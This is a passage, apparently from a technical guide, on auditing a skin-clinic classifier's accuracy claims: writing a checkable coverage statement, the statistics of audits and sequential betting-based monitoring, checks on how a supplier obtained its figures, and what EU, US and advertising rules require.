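The public gets less information. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The April 2025 text of the order refers to this provision by title but doesn't include it, and the FTC's summary of the final order omits it.

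### A full statement for the skin clinic

Suppose the clinic has set separate thresholds for patients with light and dark skin and has tested them on 1,000 later patients. It wants to promise at least 90% coverage in both groups, with a total probability of at most 10% that an unlucky calibration set breaks either promise. It therefore allows 5% for each group. The binomial calculation described earlier then gives the 825th smallest of the 899 scores for patients with light skin, and the 96th smallest of the 100 scores for patients with dark skin. The table sets a statement with invented dates and results beside a misleading version:

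| Part | Statement an auditor can check | Misleading version, and its fault |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The list contains the confirmed diagnosis. The figures don't apply separately to lists with one diagnosis. | "92% accurate." Readers will think the top diagnosis is right 92% of the time, when the figure is 82%. |
| Population | All adults photographed at the main branch with its current camera. | "For every patient." The promise is an average within each group, and nobody tested children or other branches. |
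| Dates | Calibration patients: January to December 2025. Test patients: January to June 2026. | No dates. The test may be years old. |
| Model version | Version 4.2, identified by a digital fingerprint of the program file. | "Our latest AI." The latest version may not be the one that the supplier tested. |
| α and δ | At least 90% coverage in each group (α = 10%), with at most a 10% chance that the calibration set breaks either promise (δ). | "Guaranteed." There is no target and no allowance for bad luck. |
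| Calibration | 899 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, none used in training. | "Based on 50,000 images." These are the training images, which can't support the promise. |
| Set size and answer rate | On average, 2.8 diagnoses for light skin and 5.6 for dark skin. Every patient gets a list. | "Short, clear lists." There is no number, so the lists could have nine entries. |
| Test results by group | Light skin: 828 of 900 lists contained the diagnosis. Dark skin: 94 of 100. | "Works equally well on all skin." Coverage is similar, but the lists for dark skin are twice as long. |
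| Who judged correctness | A pathologist, or a dermatologist who re-examined the patient after six months. Neither saw the list. Another 40 patients never returned. | "Confirmed by experts." The experts may have seen the list first, or checked only the easy cases. |
| Assumption | Future patients in each group are independent draws from the same population as the calibration patients. | None. Readers can't tell when the claim stops being true. |
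| What voids it | A new version, camera, branch, referral rule or definition of a diagnosis. Otherwise it expires on 30 June 2027. | "Always up to date." The supplier may change the model without telling anyone. |

Parts of the misleading version could be literally true. The lists did contain the right diagnosis for 922 of the 1,000 test patients, and the supplier may well have used 50,000 images, so the auditor has to find out what each number refers to.

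The statement belongs in a contract or technical file, not on a doctor's screen.

### How far below 90% a fair result can fall

An auditor who tests the clinic's lists on fresh patients will rarely measure exactly the promised coverage. The arithmetic is easiest for the clinic's original promise, with a single threshold at the 900th smallest of 999 calibration scores and a marginal guarantee of 90%. As Boman notes, chance enters twice, through the calibration set and through the test patients. With n calibration and m test cases, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is

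√(α(1 − α)(n + 1 + m)/((n + 2)m)),

provided that (n + 1)α is a whole number. For n = 999, m = 1,000 and α = 10%, this is 1.3 percentage points. Each source of chance contributes about 0.95 points.

The auditor can also calculate the probability of a given result by ranking all 1,999 scores, of which 999 are from calibration and 1,000 are from test patients. The threshold is the 100th highest calibration score, so at least 120 test patients score above it exactly when at least 120 of the 219 highest scores belong to test patients. If the cases are exchangeable, the 219 cases with the highest scores are a random sample, drawn without replacement, of all 1,999. The probability that at least 120 of them are test patients is about 8%.

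The same calculation works for the stricter threshold, the 912th smallest score, which the clinic would use to promise 90% coverage with δ = 10%:

| Observed coverage in 1,000 fresh cases | Chance of this or lower, 900th score | Chance of this or lower, 912th score |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 24% | 5% |
| 88% | 8% | 1% |
| 87% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 85% | 0.04% | 0.001% |

With the ordinary threshold, a result of 88% doesn't prove a breach, because about one fair audit in 13 gives a result that low. A result of 85% is strong evidence of a problem. But with the stricter threshold, which should cover about 91.2% of patients on average, even 88% is suspicious. An auditor who knows only that the supplier promised 90% can't tell which column applies.

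The auditor should set the rule for raising an alarm before the audit begins. For the ordinary threshold, raising an alarm at 124 or more misses would wrongly flag fewer than 5% of suppliers whose cases are exchangeable. But if the clinic's true coverage had fallen to 87%, the same rule would raise no alarm about a quarter of the time, so passing such an audit is weak evidence against a small shortfall.

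More test cases reduce the standard deviation only so far. With 10,000, it is still 1.0 point because the calibration set stays the same size. But the larger test would measure this clinic's own coverage to within about 0.6 points at 95% confidence, which is more useful to the clinic than knowing whether the supplier was unlucky.

Small groups need separate samples. Only about 100 of 1,000 new patients have dark skin, so observed coverage in that group has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The auditor could recruit extra patients from that group, report their results separately, and give them less weight in any overall figure.

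### Checks on how the supplier got the figure

This arithmetic assumes that the test cases are fresh, that the supplier fixed the threshold beforehand, that every case has a label, and that the model hasn't changed. An auditor has to check each assumption.

**Reused test data.** An auditor can find direct overlap between the test data and the training or calibration data by matching patient numbers and searching for near-identical photographs. Repeated use of one test set is harder to detect. Suppose a supplier builds 20 versions that are all right 82% of the time, tests each on the same 1,000 photographs, and reports the best score. If the versions make unrelated errors, that score will average about 84.3%. Real versions tend to fail on the same cases, so the gain is usually smaller, but it still doesn't show that the chosen version is better. The auditor should ask for a log of every test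 the supplier ran and, ideally, keep a set of cases that the supplier has never seen.

An auditor needs to be able to tell whether the supplier chose its thresholds after seeing the results. For the clinic, the auditor can sort the calibration scores and confirm that the thresholds are the 825th and 96th smallest. They won't match if the supplier has adjusted them to make the lists shorter. For a selective error rate, the supplier needs a dated list of the thresholds it planned to try and the order in which it would test them. Kotte, for example, used 200 evenly spaced thresholds, kept those that answered at least 20 calibration cases, and tested them from the strictest down until one failed. None of these choices depends on which answers were right, so anyone with the data can repeat the procedure and should get the same threshold. Magesh and colleagues took a similar precaution by registering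 their questions before running them, which prevented them from later dropping questions that the tools answered well.

**Missing labels.** Of the clinic's 1,040 patients, 40 never returned for a diagnosis. Coverage was between 88.7% (922 out of 1,040), if the lists were wrong for all 40, and 92.5% (962 out of 1,040), if they were right for all 40. The test therefore can't confirm 90% without an assumption about the missing patients. Patients whose lesions healed may be less likely to return, so coverage may well differ between the missing patients and the others.

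Abstention causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, the system diagnosed 600 of 1,000 patients, made 30 errors, and referred the other 400. The auditor can check the 5% selective error rate from the answered cases alone, but only if the program recorded each decision to answer before anyone knew the correct diagnosis. Otherwise the supplier could count a wrong answer as a referral after a doctor corrected it. The auditor should also confirm that answers and referrals add up to the total number of patients.

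Labelling a random sample of referrals shows whether the system refers the right people. With a base error rate of 18%, the system would have misdiagnosed 180 of the 1,000 patients, so 150 of the 400 it referred should be among them. A random sample of 100 referrals should include 37 or 38 patients it would have misdiagnosed. If the sample includes only ten, either the base error rate has changed or the supplier's figure for it was wrong.

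The supplier may change the model without telling the clinic, so each entry in the clinic's log should include the program's version and fingerprint. If the program runs on the supplier's computers, the clinic can't inspect the file, but it can submit the same 50 photographs every morning and compare the probabilities with earlier ones. If the program's outputs are fixed, any difference beyond rounding means something has changed. A language model may give different outputs to the same question, so the clinic would have to compare averages over many attempts. Once the clinic detects a change, it has to recalibrate and repeat the test.

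### Monitoring that stays valid under repeated looks

A single audit can't detect problems that start later, so the clinic may want to check its coverage continually. But repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If the clinic tests a new batch of patients every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Dividing the 5% among twelve planned tests keeps the yearly chance within 5%, but the clinic can't then add a thirteenth test when a doctor becomes worried.

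A method based on betting lets the clinic check the results after every patient. Suppose an auditor starts with £1 of imaginary money and bets against the claim that at most 10% of lists miss the true diagnosis. The auditor suspects that the miss rate has risen to 25%, as at the second branch. Each miss multiplies the money by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, and each hit multiplies it by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83.

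If the miss rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.83 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If the miss rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Otherwise the gambler could stop at £20 and have more than £1 on average, which is impossible with such bets. This is Ville's inequality. The clinic can therefore raise an alarm as soon as the money reaches £20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

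If the miss rate is 25%, the alarm comes after roughly 35 patients. At a miss rate of 13%, the same bets would lose money and probably never raise the alarm. Bets designed for 13% multiply the money by 1.3 after a miss and by 0.967 after a hit, and they raise the alarm after about 650 patients. The auditor can put 50p on each kind of bet and watch the total. The alarm then comes after about 45 patients if the miss rate is 25%, and about 800 if it is 13%.

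A long good record also makes a later rise in misses slow to detect. After a thousand patients with few misses, almost all the money is gone, and the auditor would need a very long run of misses to win it back. The clinic can instead start a new £1 account each month and raise the alarm if any account reaches £240. Over twelve accounts, the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%, and a rise in the miss rate to 25% at the start of a month takes about 65 patients to detect.

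The monitor tests this clinic's own miss rate, so it should be paired with a guarantee that includes a δ, the allowed probability of an unlucky calibration set. Under a marginal guarantee, an unlucky calibration set could leave coverage at 89% without breaching the guarantee, and the monitor might eventually raise the alarm. With δ = 10%, the chance of an alarm while the assumptions hold is at most 15%, made up of 10% for an unlucky calibration set and 5% for the monitor's own false alarms. A clinic that wants to protect both groups of patients needs a separate account for each group.

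The order in which labels arrive can also distort the monitor's results. Biopsy results come back within days, but patients with harmless-looking lesions wait six months for a second examination. If the clinic enters cases as their results arrive, the early data will consist mainly of suspicious lesions, for which the miss rate may be higher. The clinic should enter patients in the order of their first visits, even though this delays the alarm. It could shorten the delay by re-examining a random sample of patients sooner.

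Kotte uses the same kind of betting to certify a threshold instead of raising an alarm. Here the money grows when errors are rarer than the target, and the threshold passes if the money reaches 1/δ. The final sum depends on the order of the calibration cases, so Kotte calculates it for 22 orders fixed in advance and keeps the lowest, which prevents anyone from choosing a favourable order afterwards.

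### What laws and standards require

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including many medical devices.

Article 15 requires such systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppliers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the accuracy that the supplier tested and that users can expect, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups of people. Most of the clinic's statement would fit under these headings. But neither article sets a minimum accuracy or requires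 suppliers to state a calibration size, an α or a δ. A supplier could declare "82% accuracy" on a suitable test set without promising anything about prediction sets.

The technical standards are also mostly about process. ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure the performance of classifiers, and ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company can follow both without meeting any particular error rate. IEC 61508, the software safety standard mentioned earlier, recommends statistical testing but doesn't require a conformal guarantee.

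The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, recommends independent test data, confidence intervals and results for subgroups in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. Under separate guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to the model, including how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new approval for each change. The manufacturer could still change the model without telling the clinic's auditor. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and neither document recommends a coverage guarantee.

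California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest AI models to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from those models. It doesn't cover claims about how often a skin classifier is wrong.

None of these rules requires a statistical guarantee with a stated α and δ, but advertising law applies to any figure a company chooses to publish. The FTC acted against Workado without needing a law about AI detectors, and Texas relied on its general consumer protection law in the Pieces case. But a supplier that publishes no error rate doesn't have to defend one. So a clinic that wants the full statement has to ask for it in the contract, along with access to the scores, the test log and notice of every model change.
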